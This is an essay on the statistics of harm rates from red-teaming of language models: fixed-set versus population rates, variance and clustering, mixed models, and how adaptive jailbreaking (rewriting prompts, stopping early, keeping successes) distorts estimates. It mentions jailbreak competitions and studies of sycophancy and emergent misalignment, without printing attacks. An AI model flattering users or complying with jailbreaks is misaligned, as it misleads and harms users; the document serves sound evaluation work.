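# Harm Rates on a Fixed Prompt Set and in a Population of Prompts: Which Inferences Survive Adaptive Red-Teaming

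## What does a reported harm rate estimate?

A harm rate is the percentage of an AI model's responses that count as harmful in a safety test. Testers send the model requests it should refuse, classify each response as harmful or harmless, and publish either the harm rate or the percentage of requests the model refused. Developers report these figures when they release a model, and outside testers use them to rank models. A harm rate may describe only the requests on the testers' list, or it may serve as an estimate for a much larger set of requests that nobody sent. A figure that is precise for the list can be a very imprecise estimate for the larger set. The rate is even harder to interpret when testers choose requests after seeing how the model handled earlier ones, as a serious attacker would.

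### The parts of a safety test

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a model, and a response is the text that the model returns. A language model builds its response piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it has just computed. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and full compliance the next, even if nothing else changes. The response also depends on settings such as the temperature, a number that controls how often the model draws less likely pieces, and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator puts before the user's text. Any one response is a sample from everything the model might have produced under those settings.

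A judge then decides whether the response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model applying a written policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, describes grading models that check whether a response breaks company policy. A harm rate is always a rate of judged harm, and it can differ from the true rate because a judge's false alarms and misses need not cancel. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems each produce a truly harmful response half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge's errors lean towards false alarms on one system and towards misses on the other, so the expected harm rates are 60% and 46% respectively.

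Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make a model misbehave, as an attacker would. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals. Much red-teaming produces no rate, because a tester who only wants to show that a model is capable of some bad behaviour needs only one example. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. Testers who do count usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of harmful goals) for which the judge records a harmful response.

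Many such figures had been published by the end of 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a safety index based on five sets of test prompts. The index combines a model's refusal rate, the percentage of harmful requests it refuses, with the rate at which it answers harmless ones, so that a model can't come top by refusing everything. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the red-teaming company Gray Swan, puts the chance of a "break" within one attempt on its chemical-weapons benchmark at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

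These harm rates alone don't show which model is safest. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers elicit responses, the scoring rule, the threat model (the sort of attacker the test assumes) and how the testers sample. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Much also remains uncertain when the model version, settings and judge are fixed, as the discussion below assumes.

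### Three quantities behind one percentage

In a test with prompts numbered 1 to n, the per-prompt probability p_i is the chance that the judge labels one response to prompt i harmful. Testers can't observe p_i directly. Sending the prompt once gives them a single label, harmful or harmless, but if they send it many times, they can approximate p_i by the share of responses labeled harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues did this for 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings, with chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. Averaged over the requests, the chance of a harmful response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An average rate of 20% could therefore come from a set in which every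 prompt works one time in five, or from one in which a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do.

With p_i in hand, three quantities come apart.

The observed share, S, is the fraction of responses in one completed run that the judge labelled harmful. If the testers drew one response for each of n prompts, and Y_i is 1 if response i was labelled harmful and 0 otherwise, then S = (1/n) × (Y_1 + … + Y_n). Chouldechova and colleagues call a claim about what happened in a completed run descriptive. In their example, a team's new jailbreak scores 0.65 and an older one scores 0.40. The new jailbreak certainly scored higher, but the two scores alone do not show whether it would do better next time.

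The fixed-set rate, F, is the average per-prompt probability over the prompts tested: F = (1/n) × (p_1 + … + p_n). If the testers sent the same n prompts repeatedly, the share of harmful responses would approach F. Statisticians call F a finite-sample estimand because it describes only those n prompts.

The population rate, μ, also called the superpopulation estimand, is the average per-prompt probability over a wider distribution of prompts, D, that the tester has stated. D could be every message that users sent to a chatbot last month, or every prompt that some prompt-writing program could produce. If X is a prompt drawn from D and p(X) is that prompt's probability, then μ = E[p(X)], where E means the average over all such draws. To use the tested prompts as evidence about μ, the tester needs some reason to think that they represent D. Kaur calls this "distributional validity" and lists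 it among the minimum requirements for any inference from a test to deployment. Whether a suitable D exists for harmful prompts is a hard question.

The surest way to tell the three apart is to imagine running the study again and to ask what would be different.

| Quantity | Definition | What would differ in a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed share, S | fraction of responses judged harmful in one completed run | nothing: the run is over and the record stands |
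| Fixed-set rate, F | (1/n) × (p_1 + … + p_n) | the responses only |
| Population rate, μ | E[p(X)], with X drawn from D | the prompts, and the responses to them |

OpenAI estimated two such targets when it measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Sycophancy is milder than most of what red teams look for, but the arithmetic is the same. In an "offline" evaluation, OpenAI ran its models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of about 64%. For an "online" measurement, OpenAI randomly sampled the models' responses from early trials with real users and found that the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

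The improvements are reassuringly similar in size. But 0.145 does not estimate the level of sycophancy in ordinary conversations with GPT-4o, because the offline messages were chosen for their tendency to provoke it. The online sample represents the traffic in the trial, whereas the offline results describe only the offline set unless there is a further argument for generalizing them.

### Ten prompts, two answers

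Suppose a tester has ten prompts, and we know each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, which a real tester would not. Five of the prompts never produce one. Two do so with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.6, and the last one always does. The probabilities add up to 2, so the fixed-set rate F is 20%.

The tester sends each prompt once and gets three harmful responses. The observed share S is 30%.

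An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to learn, which here could be F or μ. An estimator is the rule that turns the data into a guess. The obvious estimator for both F and μ is the observed share, so the tester's guess is 30% either way. This is a large part of why people confuse the two estimands.

A confidence interval is a range around the guess, and like the guess it comes from a rule. Suppose the rule is simply the observed share plus or minus 15 percentage points. In this run it gives a range from 15% to 45%, which happens to contain the true 20%. The tester cannot know that, and can only ask how reliable the rule is. Coverage measures this reliability as how often the range contains the estimand over repetitions of the study.

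What counts as a repeat depends on the estimand. If the estimand is F, a repeat means sending the same ten prompts again. One prompt always produces a harmful response, so every repeat has at least one. Multiplying out the probabilities for the other prompts gives exactly one harmful response in 26% of repeats, two in 51%, three in 20%, and four or more in about 3%. The range contains 20% whenever the count is one, two or three, so its coverage is 97%.

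Suppose instead that the estimand is μ, and that the tester drew the ten prompts at random from an enormous pool with the same mix of prompts: half never fail, a fifth fail with probability 0.1, and a tenth each fail with probability 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The population rate is also 20%, but each repeat now draws ten new prompts, which may be quite unlike the old ones. About a third of such draws contain no always-failing prompt, and some contain two or three. Over these repeats, the count of harmful responses is zero 11% of the time and four or more 12% of the time. The range excludes μ in all those cases, so coverage is 77%.

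The tester's data were the same in both cases, including the three harmful responses and the range from 15% to 45%. Only the estimand changed, yet the rule went from missing in about one study in 35 to nearly one in four. A confidence interval for a harm rate therefore makes no sense until someone has specified which rate is being estimated.

Collecting more responses to each prompt helps in estimating F much more than in estimating μ. If the tester sent each of the ten prompts a thousand times, they would know F almost exactly, but μ would remain quite uncertain because the estimate would still come from only ten prompts. Standard formulas give the width of each interval.

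### Where the distinction comes from

Statisticians faced this choice a century ago in randomised experiments, where a researcher treats some units (plots of land, say, or patients) and leaves others alone. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (Ding, Li and Miratrix, 2017) describes the framework from the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work. In this framework, each unit has one fixed outcome with the treatment and another without it, and chance enters only when the researcher decides at random which units to treat. The treated units are then a simple random sample from a finite list, so ordinary survey-sampling theory applies to them.

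The alternative is to treat the units as independent draws from a hypothetical infinite population, the superpopulation, and to estimate that population's average. Ding and colleagues note that Neyman's version does not require assuming that the units represent anything beyond themselves. The superpopulation version has simpler mathematics, but it rests on a sampling assumption that they call "typically untenable", since most studies do not sample their units from a larger population.

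*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Kline and Masten, 2025) traces the usual labels for the two views, "design-based" and "super-population", to the survey-sampling literature. It also shows how much can remain unknown even when a study includes every unit of interest. In its example, each of six units has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and an experiment reveals only one of them. The true average effect is 0.55, but the observed outcomes and the knowledge that every outcome lies between 0 and 1 establish only that the effect is between −1/6 and 5/6. To learn more, Kline and Masten use the random assignment, and the coverage of their intervals refers to repeated re-assignments of treatment among the same six units.

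A safety test on a fixed list of prompts has a similar structure. The prompts correspond to the units, and the model's random sampling corresponds to the researcher's coin toss. One difference is that the researcher knows the coin's odds, whereas the odds in a safety test are the p_i, which the tester is trying to learn about. But in both cases the list is fixed and the randomness is physical, so a tester who wants to estimate F doesn't need to imagine a larger population.

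Work on language-model testing has often started by assuming a population of questions. Miller (2024), writing at the AI company Anthropic, supposes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the questions in a test were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Each score is then the average for its question, which in a harm test is p_i, plus random noise. Miller's confidence intervals are for the population average, which the paper identifies with the underlying skill the test is meant to measure. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the same idea in a two-level model. Each prompt's probability of a correct answer is drawn from an unknown distribution with mean μ, and the model then generates k responses to that prompt. Both works concern correct answers, but the same set-up applies when the event counted is a harmful response. The assumption of a population is arguably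 harder to accept for harm tests, because it is harder to picture the population a jailbreak came from than a population of school mathematics problems from which a test-writer picked some.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as AI 800-3 in February 2026. The paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. The same two quantities, calculated for harmful responses instead of correct ones, are the fixed-set rate and the population rate.

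NIST's *New Report*, the agency's overview of the document, says that evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure that readers could interpret as either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. It adds that intervals for generalized accuracy must be wider to allow for the selection of the items, and that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST asks evaluators to choose the target that fits their purpose and to state which one they chose.

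A developer checking whether last week's patch fixed a known list of failures wants F, the harm rate on that fixed list. If a regulator wants to know how the model will behave in public, the relevant quantity is μ, the harm rate in the population of prompts, or something like it, and the regulator will be badly misled by an interval calculated for F.

### How a red team adapts

Both of NIST's targets assume that the questions existed before the model answered any of them, as they do in an examination. This is often untrue of red-teaming. When red-teaming is adaptive, the model's earlier responses influence which prompts the testers try, keep or report. This can happen in several ways, often more than one in the same study.

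- Testers choose the next prompt in the light of earlier responses. For Hazard Hunt, a public competition that it ran in November 2026, Gray Swan gives 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8% per attempt. An attempt there is a user message, and a participant who finds a weak spot has every reason to send more messages near it. The 2.8% is a perfectly good observed share. But the mix of messages behind it depended on how the models responded, and on who was persistent: of 4,508 red-teamers, 1,179 achieved a break.

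- Testers stop early. Imagine resending a prompt with p_i = 0.1 until the first harmful response arrives, and then reporting the share of harmful responses so far. Sometimes the first try succeeds and the share is 100%; sometimes it takes thirty tries. Averaged over many such runs the reported share is about 26%, though the true probability is 10% throughout.

- Testers rewrite prompts. They reword a request that the model refused and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. One automated method that Chouldechova and colleagues examine revises each prompt over 500 steps before the testers draw the single response that counts. The goal, meaning the harmful request that the attacker wants fulfilled, stays the same throughout, but it is no longer obvious whether "the prompt" is the first wording, the last one, or the whole process of revision.

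- Testers keep only the successes. A prompt that worked goes into the collection and a prompt that failed goes in the bin. Gray Swan uses its competitions as a source of the attacks it tests with, which is a sensible way to find strong attacks. It also means that somebody has to separate strength from luck. In the example with ten prompts, a prompt with probability 0.1 that happened to produce a harmful response looks, after one try, exactly like the prompt that always does.

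- Developers change the model after the test. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it improved its safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many different requests) that intensive automated red-teaming had turned up. This is what red-teaming is for. But every p_i belongs to a particular version of the system, so the old rate describes something that is no longer in service, and a second run on the old prompts tests the repair against the very attacks that prompted it.

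The observed share is still an accurate record of what happened. Repeating a test with a list fixed in advance means sending the same prompts again, but with an adaptive tester, a different response to the first prompt would have led to a different second prompt, and so to another list with its own fixed-set rate. The tester can still define F for the list that resulted, but the responses that shaped the list are no longer neutral evidence about F. The prompts are also not a random sample for estimating μ, whatever D was, because the tester found them by looking for weaknesses.

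For each kind of adaptivity, we therefore need to determine whether the reported figure still estimates the fixed-set rate, the population rate or neither, and what the testers would have had to record, rerun or redefine to get a valid interval.

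## How wide should the interval be for each rate?

The ten-prompt example used a flat margin of 15 points either way, but testers normally calculate the margin from the variance, which measures how much an estimate scatters over repeats of the study. The square root of the variance is the standard error. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), a margin of 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share gives an interval that contains the estimand in 95% of repeats. A repeat of the study redraws the prompts for μ but not for F, so each rate has its own variance and margin.

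### The two variances

Suppose the tester sends each of n prompts K times, and the responses are independent given the prompts. The label on a response to prompt i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise. The label equals its own square, so both have mean p_i. The label's variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which is p_i − p_i², or p_i(1 − p_i). This is largest, at 0.25, for a prompt that works half the time, and zero for a prompt that always or never works.

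The observed share S is the sum of all nK labels divided by nK. Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a quantity by nK divides its variance by (nK)². Each prompt contributes K labels, so with the prompts held fixed

Var(S) = K × Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (nK)² = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (n²K).

This is the variance for the fixed-set rate.

For the population rate, let s_i be the share of prompt i's K responses that the judge labelled harmful, so that S is the average of the s_i. If the tester drew the prompt at random, s_i can miss μ for two reasons. The prompt's own probability p differs from μ, by an amount whose variance is Var(p). And s_i differs from p because K responses are only a sample, which adds a variance of p(1 − p)/K for that prompt and E(p(1 − p))/K on average. The sampling error averages to zero whichever prompt came up, so the two deviations are uncorrelated and their variances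 add. Averaging over n independently drawn prompts divides the total by n:

Var(S) = [Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/K] / n.

Current practice in language-model testing goes back to Miller, who set out this decomposition in 2024.

In both formulas, K divides only the part of the variance that comes from the responses. With enough responses per prompt, the tester can therefore bring the fixed-set variance as close to zero as they want. The population variance never falls below Var(p)/n, which the tester can reduce only by adding prompts.

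### Two hundred prompts, three margins

Suppose a test has 200 prompts and K = 10. The per-prompt probability is 0.02 for 180 of the prompts and 0.6 for the other 20. The fixed-set rate is (180 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.6)/200 = 7.8%.

The sum of p_i(1 − p_i) is 180 × 0.0196 + 20 × 0.24 = 8.328. Dividing by 200² × 10 gives a variance of 0.0000208, so F has a standard error of 0.46 points and a margin of 0.9 points.

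For μ, suppose the tester drew the prompts from a population with the same mix, nine parts to one. Then Var(p) is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.02)² = 0.0303, and E(p(1 − p)) is 8.328/200 = 0.0416. The variance is (0.0303 + 0.0042)/200 = 0.000172, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the margin is 2.6 points. Nearly all of the variance comes from how many weak spots the 200 prompts happened to include.

Many testers would instead apply the binomial formula for a proportion, S(1 − S)/(nK), which treats all 2,000 responses as independent draws with the same probability of harm. With about 156 harmful responses, this gives a margin of 1.2 points, which is too wide for F and too narrow for μ.

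This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Write W for the average of p(1 − p) and V for the variance of the p's. W equals the average of p minus the average of p², and the average of p² is the square of the average plus V. So W = F − F² − V, which rearranges to

F(1 − F) = W + V.

The binomial formula divides this whole quantity by nK. Over the same denominator, the three variances are

- fixed set: W / (nK)
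- binomial: (W + V) / (nK)
- population: (W + KV) / (nK).

The binomial formula includes the variance between prompts once. It should leave that variance out for F, because the prompts are the same in every repeat, and count it K times for μ, because all K responses to a prompt depend on a single draw from the population. The binomial interval is therefore too wide for F whenever the prompts differ, and too narrow for μ whenever they differ and K is more than 1. In the example, a nominal 95% interval of plus or minus 1.2 points would contain F about 99% of the time and μ about 63% of the time. An interval with the fixed-set margin would contain μ only about 50% of the time. Miller warns more generally that a standard error pooled over all the answers is inconsistent, meaning that it stays wrong however much data is collected.

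The next table varies the design and keeps the mix of prompts the same.

| Prompts × responses to each | Total responses | Margin for F | Margin for μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 200 × 10 | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 200 × 100 | 20,000 | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

Going from 2,000 responses to 20,000 on the same 200 prompts takes a mere 0.2 points off the margin for μ. Spreading the original 2,000 over ten times as many prompts halves it. (With K = 1 the binomial formula is right for μ, as the last row shows.)

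If responses were the only cost, a tester estimating μ would send each prompt once. But good prompts are expensive to write and check. If a prompt costs c times as much as a response, the estimate is most precise for a given budget when K is near the square root of c × W/V. With c = 100 and the mix above, K is about 12.

### Why one response per prompt is not enough

With a single response per prompt, the tester can estimate the variance for μ, which is μ(1 − μ)/n, but not the variance for F.

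A harm rate of 20% can come from a uniform set, where every prompt works one time in five, or from an all-or-nothing set, where a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do. If the tester draws prompts at random and sends each one once, each label has a 20% chance of being harmful in either case. The fixed-set variance is 0.16/n for the uniform set and zero for the all-or-nothing set, but the tester can't tell from the labels which one applies.

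Two responses per prompt are enough to distinguish the uniform set from the all-or-nothing set. Both responses are harmful for 4% of prompts in the uniform set and 20% in the all-or-nothing set. In general, the chance that both are harmful is μ² + Var(p), so agreement between repeated responses shows how much the probability of a harmful response varies across prompts.

With K of 2 or more, the tester can estimate each variance from the shares s_i. For μ, the estimate is the sample variance of the s_i across prompts, divided by n. For F, it is Σ s_i(1 − s_i) / [n²(K − 1)]. The divisor uses K − 1 rather than K because s_i(1 − s_i) is, on average, only (K − 1)/K of the value it estimates. When K = 1, every s_i is 0 or 1, so the formula for F gives 0/0.

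To estimate Var(p) alone, a tester has to subtract the sampling error from the spread of the s_i. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) drew five answers to each of 500 mathematics questions and estimated the between-question variance of the difference between two models. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70%, even when resampling expanded the data to 2,000 questions. The extra questions didn't help because the error has the same sign on every question. *Beyond the Singular* omits the correction and so counts some of the sampling error twice, though in the 200-prompt example this would only raise the margin from 2.6 to 2.7 points.

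Some testers use the bootstrap, which resamples the data thousands of times and measures how much the estimate varies. The choice of what to resample is again a choice of estimand. Resampling responses within each prompt gives an interval for F, and resampling whole prompts, each with all its responses, gives one for μ. Pooling all 2,000 responses and resampling from the pool repeats the binomial mistake. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026), a benchmark of models on soil questions, is unusually clear about its choice. It resamples the 10 or 20 repeated responses within each item, widens the intervals slightly to correct for the factor of (K − 1)/K, and states that they describe repeated calls on those items, "not performance on new monitoring sites".

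Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model give (nearly) the same response every time and so leaves little or no response noise to estimate. For a one-word answer, zero temperature rounds each probability to 0 or 1. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding would triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and it can also shift the average. On the 200 prompts, the same rounding would raise the harm rate from 7.8% to 10% and widen the margin for μ from 2.6 to 4.2 points. Real responses are longer than one word, so the effect will rarely be this simple, but the tester would still be measuring the p_i of a different system from the one that people use.

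### How large the two parts are in practice

The benefit of extra responses per question depends on how V compares with W. If question difficulty is spread evenly, as in one of Miller's examples, W is twice V. Compared with one response per question, two cut the variance of the estimate of μ by a third and four cut it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

Sampling more answers per question reduces the variance by amounts that differ a good deal. *Beyond the Singular* compared one answer per question with 50. On MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, the standard error for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.65 points to 1.00, so the variance fell by more than 60%. On IFEval, a set of 541 instruction-following prompts, the standard error for the larger Llama 3.1 70B fell from 1.64 points to 1.42, so the variance fell by about a quarter.

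Wang collected the largest body of evidence, from more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation among answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to which questions the test included. An interval for one specific set of questions needs to include only prediction noise. But rerunning a fixed set doesn't measure data noise, so Wang faults a published benchmark for basing its confidence intervals on reruns alone.

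Comparing the totals of repeated runs is also an inefficient way to measure prediction noise. If a tester runs a 100-question test five times and estimates the variance from the five totals, the estimate is very erratic. Computing the variance for each question and then averaging uses the same data, and in Wang's simulation the variance of that estimate was about 500 times smaller.

Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, but the finding concerns differences between two models on the same questions, where much of the shared difficulty cancels out. A single model's harm rate has no such cancellation, so the finding does not show that an interval for F is nearly good enough for μ. In the 200-prompt example, W is larger than V, but at K = 10 the prompts contribute seven times as much variance as the responses. The balance also depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test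 of reasoning about code, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, although the total was similar. Wang also notes that all the data come from tests of correctness and that the analysis does not account for related questions.

### Related prompts

The formula for μ assumes that the tester drew the n prompts independently, but red teams rarely write prompts that way. They reword one harmful request several times or fill one template with a dozen topics, and a model that complies with one version will often comply with the others.

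Suppose the 200 prompts are 40 requests in five wordings each, and that wording doesn't affect the probability of a harmful response. Then the tester has 40 draws from the population, with 50 responses to each. The variance is (0.0303 + 0.0416/50)/40, and the margin for μ is 5.5 points instead of 2.6. The margin for F stays at 0.9 points because F is the rate on this fixed list, regardless of how the prompts were chosen.

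Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrowed from the social sciences, handle the cases in between, where related prompts behave somewhat alike. For every pair of prompts in the same cluster, the method multiplies the two prompts' deviations from the overall average. It then sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If related prompts tend to land on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens. The products roughly cancel if the prompts are unrelated.

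Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (questions about passages of text) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages of text) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,030 independent ones, and that an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true value roughly 48% of the time. RACE-H has a similar format but is hardly affected by clustering, perhaps partly because it has about three questions per cluster, compared with DROP's sixteen. The tester therefore has to calculate the effect of clustering from the data, because a test's format is a poor guide to it. None of these is a harm test. A set of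 jailbreaks built from a few templates seems likelier to resemble DROP than RACE-H, but that is a guess.

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave more broadly. It uses the prompt as the unit of inference because treating responses to the same prompt as independent "would inflate every sample size". In one experiment, 27.7% of 2,100 responses to 83 prompts from the fine-tuned models were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. The binomial formula would have given an interval from 25.8% to 29.6%. Eight of the prompts got 50 responses per model and the rest got four, so a pooled percentage gives those eight more than half of the weight. When K differs between prompts, a tester who wants F as defined here, with every prompt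 counting equally, should average the s_i rather than the responses.

### Mixed models

The methods so far make no assumption about the shape of the distribution of p. A generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, does make one, and in return it can give narrower intervals. In its simplest form it says that

log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = a + u_i,

where a is the AI model's general level and u_i is the amount by which prompt i is easier or harder than usual. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, positive or negative, while p_i stays between 0 and 1. The u_i are "random effects": the analyst assumes that they come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width. The model is "mixed" because a is a fixed number and the u_i are random draws. Averaging p over the fitted bell curve gives an estimate of μ.

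Keller and colleagues tested this approach for the NIST report, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (assorted reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). They compared three kinds of interval. The first used the simple average, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. It was much too wide for benchmark accuracy, the counterpart of F, but valid for generalized accuracy, the counterpart of μ. The second used a "regression-free" method, which averages several trials per question without fitting a model. Its intervals were far narrower for benchmark accuracy and somewhat narrower for generalized accuracy. The third used the GLMM, which gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with the narrowest intervals of the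 three.

A GLMM also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. The method also separates variance between questions from variance within them. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. They answered any given table question more consistently, but the table questions differed more from one another. This is expected from the identity above, because two tasks with the same average have the same W + V, so more of one means less of the other. In a harm test, the split helps a developer plan repairs, because a few prompts that nearly always elicit harm call for different fixes than many prompts that occasionally do.

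NIST says that GLMMs do well "when well specified", and that they rely on more assumptions than the regression-free methods but offer some ways to check them. Of those assumptions, I would put most weight on the one that the random effects are normally distributed.

In the 200-prompt example, the log-odds are −3.9 for 180 prompts and 0.4 for the other 20. A bell curve fitted to these two values would place many prompts where there are none, so a tester with data like these should check the fit before trusting the narrower interval. All three of NIST's benchmarks measure accuracy, and harm rates may well be more clustered than accuracy rates.

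Safety researchers also use mixed models to avoid counting repeated runs as new prompts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), whose benchmarks include the safety test SafetyBench, gives each prompt its own random effect because the same prompt recurs across runs and search settings.

### Small samples

Every margin above is 1.96 times a standard error, which assumes that the estimated rate follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked this assumption by simulating tens of thousands of tests, each with between 3 and 100 questions and a known true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate in 92.5% of tests. The interval also works poorly at low rates. One harmful response in 100 gives 1% plus or minus 2 points, which includes negative rates, and no harmful responses gives an interval of zero width.

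Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. For one harmful response in 100, it runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. The Bayesian interval comes from treating all rates as equally likely at first and then updating on the data. The Clopper-Pearson interval, another well-known method, guarantees its coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

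These intervals assume that every label has the same chance of being harmful, which is true for μ when the tester draws prompts at random and sends each one once, but not for F, where the p_i differ. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) proves that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval remains valid for the average of unequal probabilities at any confidence level of 50% or more. A tester with K = 1 can therefore still report a valid interval for F, with roughly the binomial width.

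The one-sided version's lower limit is slightly too high when exactly one trial succeeds. Bancal and Sekatski (2022) confirm this in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* and give a formula that corrects it. By Mattner and Tasto's result, the actual coverage of a nominal 95% limit never drops below 94.8%, so few testers will notice the error. For an upper limit, which a safety case usually needs, the problem arises only when all responses but one are harmful.

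For μ with repeated responses, the sample of prompts can be small even when the number of responses is huge. Suppose 1% of a population's prompts always work and the rest never do. About 13% of random samples of 200 prompts will contain none that work, and sending each prompt a thousand times will not change that. Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem, because they too rely on having many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulated data came from the same distributions that the Bayesian model assumed, which favors that model. When they varied the assumptions, its coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal intervals.

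## When can a prompt set stand for a wider population?

To estimate the population rate μ, a tester needs a named distribution of prompts, a procedure for drawing from it, and evidence that the tested prompts were drawn that way. Suppose a developer logs the ten million messages that users sent last month and uses a program to pick 2,000 of them at random. The log is the distribution, random selection is the procedure, and the program's code is the evidence that the procedure was followed. The harm rate on those 2,000 prompts estimates the harm rate over the whole log, and the standard margin for μ is valid. Few published harm rates come from samples drawn this way.

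### Where test prompts come from

OpenAI describes the tests that developers run before a release as a mix of synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts, and real user prompts chosen for their difficulty. How well a prompt set can represent a wider population depends on which of these it contains.

Usage logs have the clearest link to ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, uses de-identified conversations from a recent deployment to simulate the deployment of a candidate model. But even a perfect random sample from a log represents only that log, which records what recent users wrote to an earlier model. If a new model refuses different requests, users will soon send it different messages.

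Logs are also difficult to use because the relevant messages can be rare. If one message in 10,000 contains a request the model should refuse, a random sample of 2,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none. Testers therefore pick out the difficult messages, as OpenAI did for its offline sycophancy test. The harm rate on the selected messages can't then be used to estimate the rate in the log, unless the testers know how much more likely each difficult message was to be selected.

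Experts who write prompts to cover a policy don't have this problem, because they can write as many prompts as they like about a rare harm. But the harm rate on their list depends on how many prompts they write about each rule. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 40% of the prompts about one rule and 2% of the prompts about another. With equal numbers of prompts, the harm rate is 21%. If one real request in a hundred concerns the first rule and the rest concern the second, the rate weighted by use is 2.4%. A tester who knows the usage shares can make this correction, but it assumes that the experts' prompts about each rule are about as hard to refuse as the ones users send.

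Other sets consist of prompts that once worked, gathered from competitions, online forums or earlier red-teaming. A random sample from such an archive can stand for the archive, but there is little apparent reason to expect it to stand for the prompts attackers will try next month, especially if the archived prompts worked on a different model.

A prompt-writing program is a simpler case than any of these. If a tester runs it a thousand times with the same settings and a fresh random seed each time, the results are independent draws from a distribution, and the program itself defines the infinite population they come from. The resulting estimate of μ is valid, but only for that program's output.

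### A threat model as a distribution over goals

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers define the population before they collect any prompts, in what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- success criteria, which determine whether a given response to a given request truly counts as undesirable
- a goal distribution, from which the harmful requests come
- conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

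In practice, the judge then stands in for the success criteria, and the list of requests stands in for the goal distribution. The estimand is the probability that an attack under those conditions succeeds for a goal drawn from that distribution.

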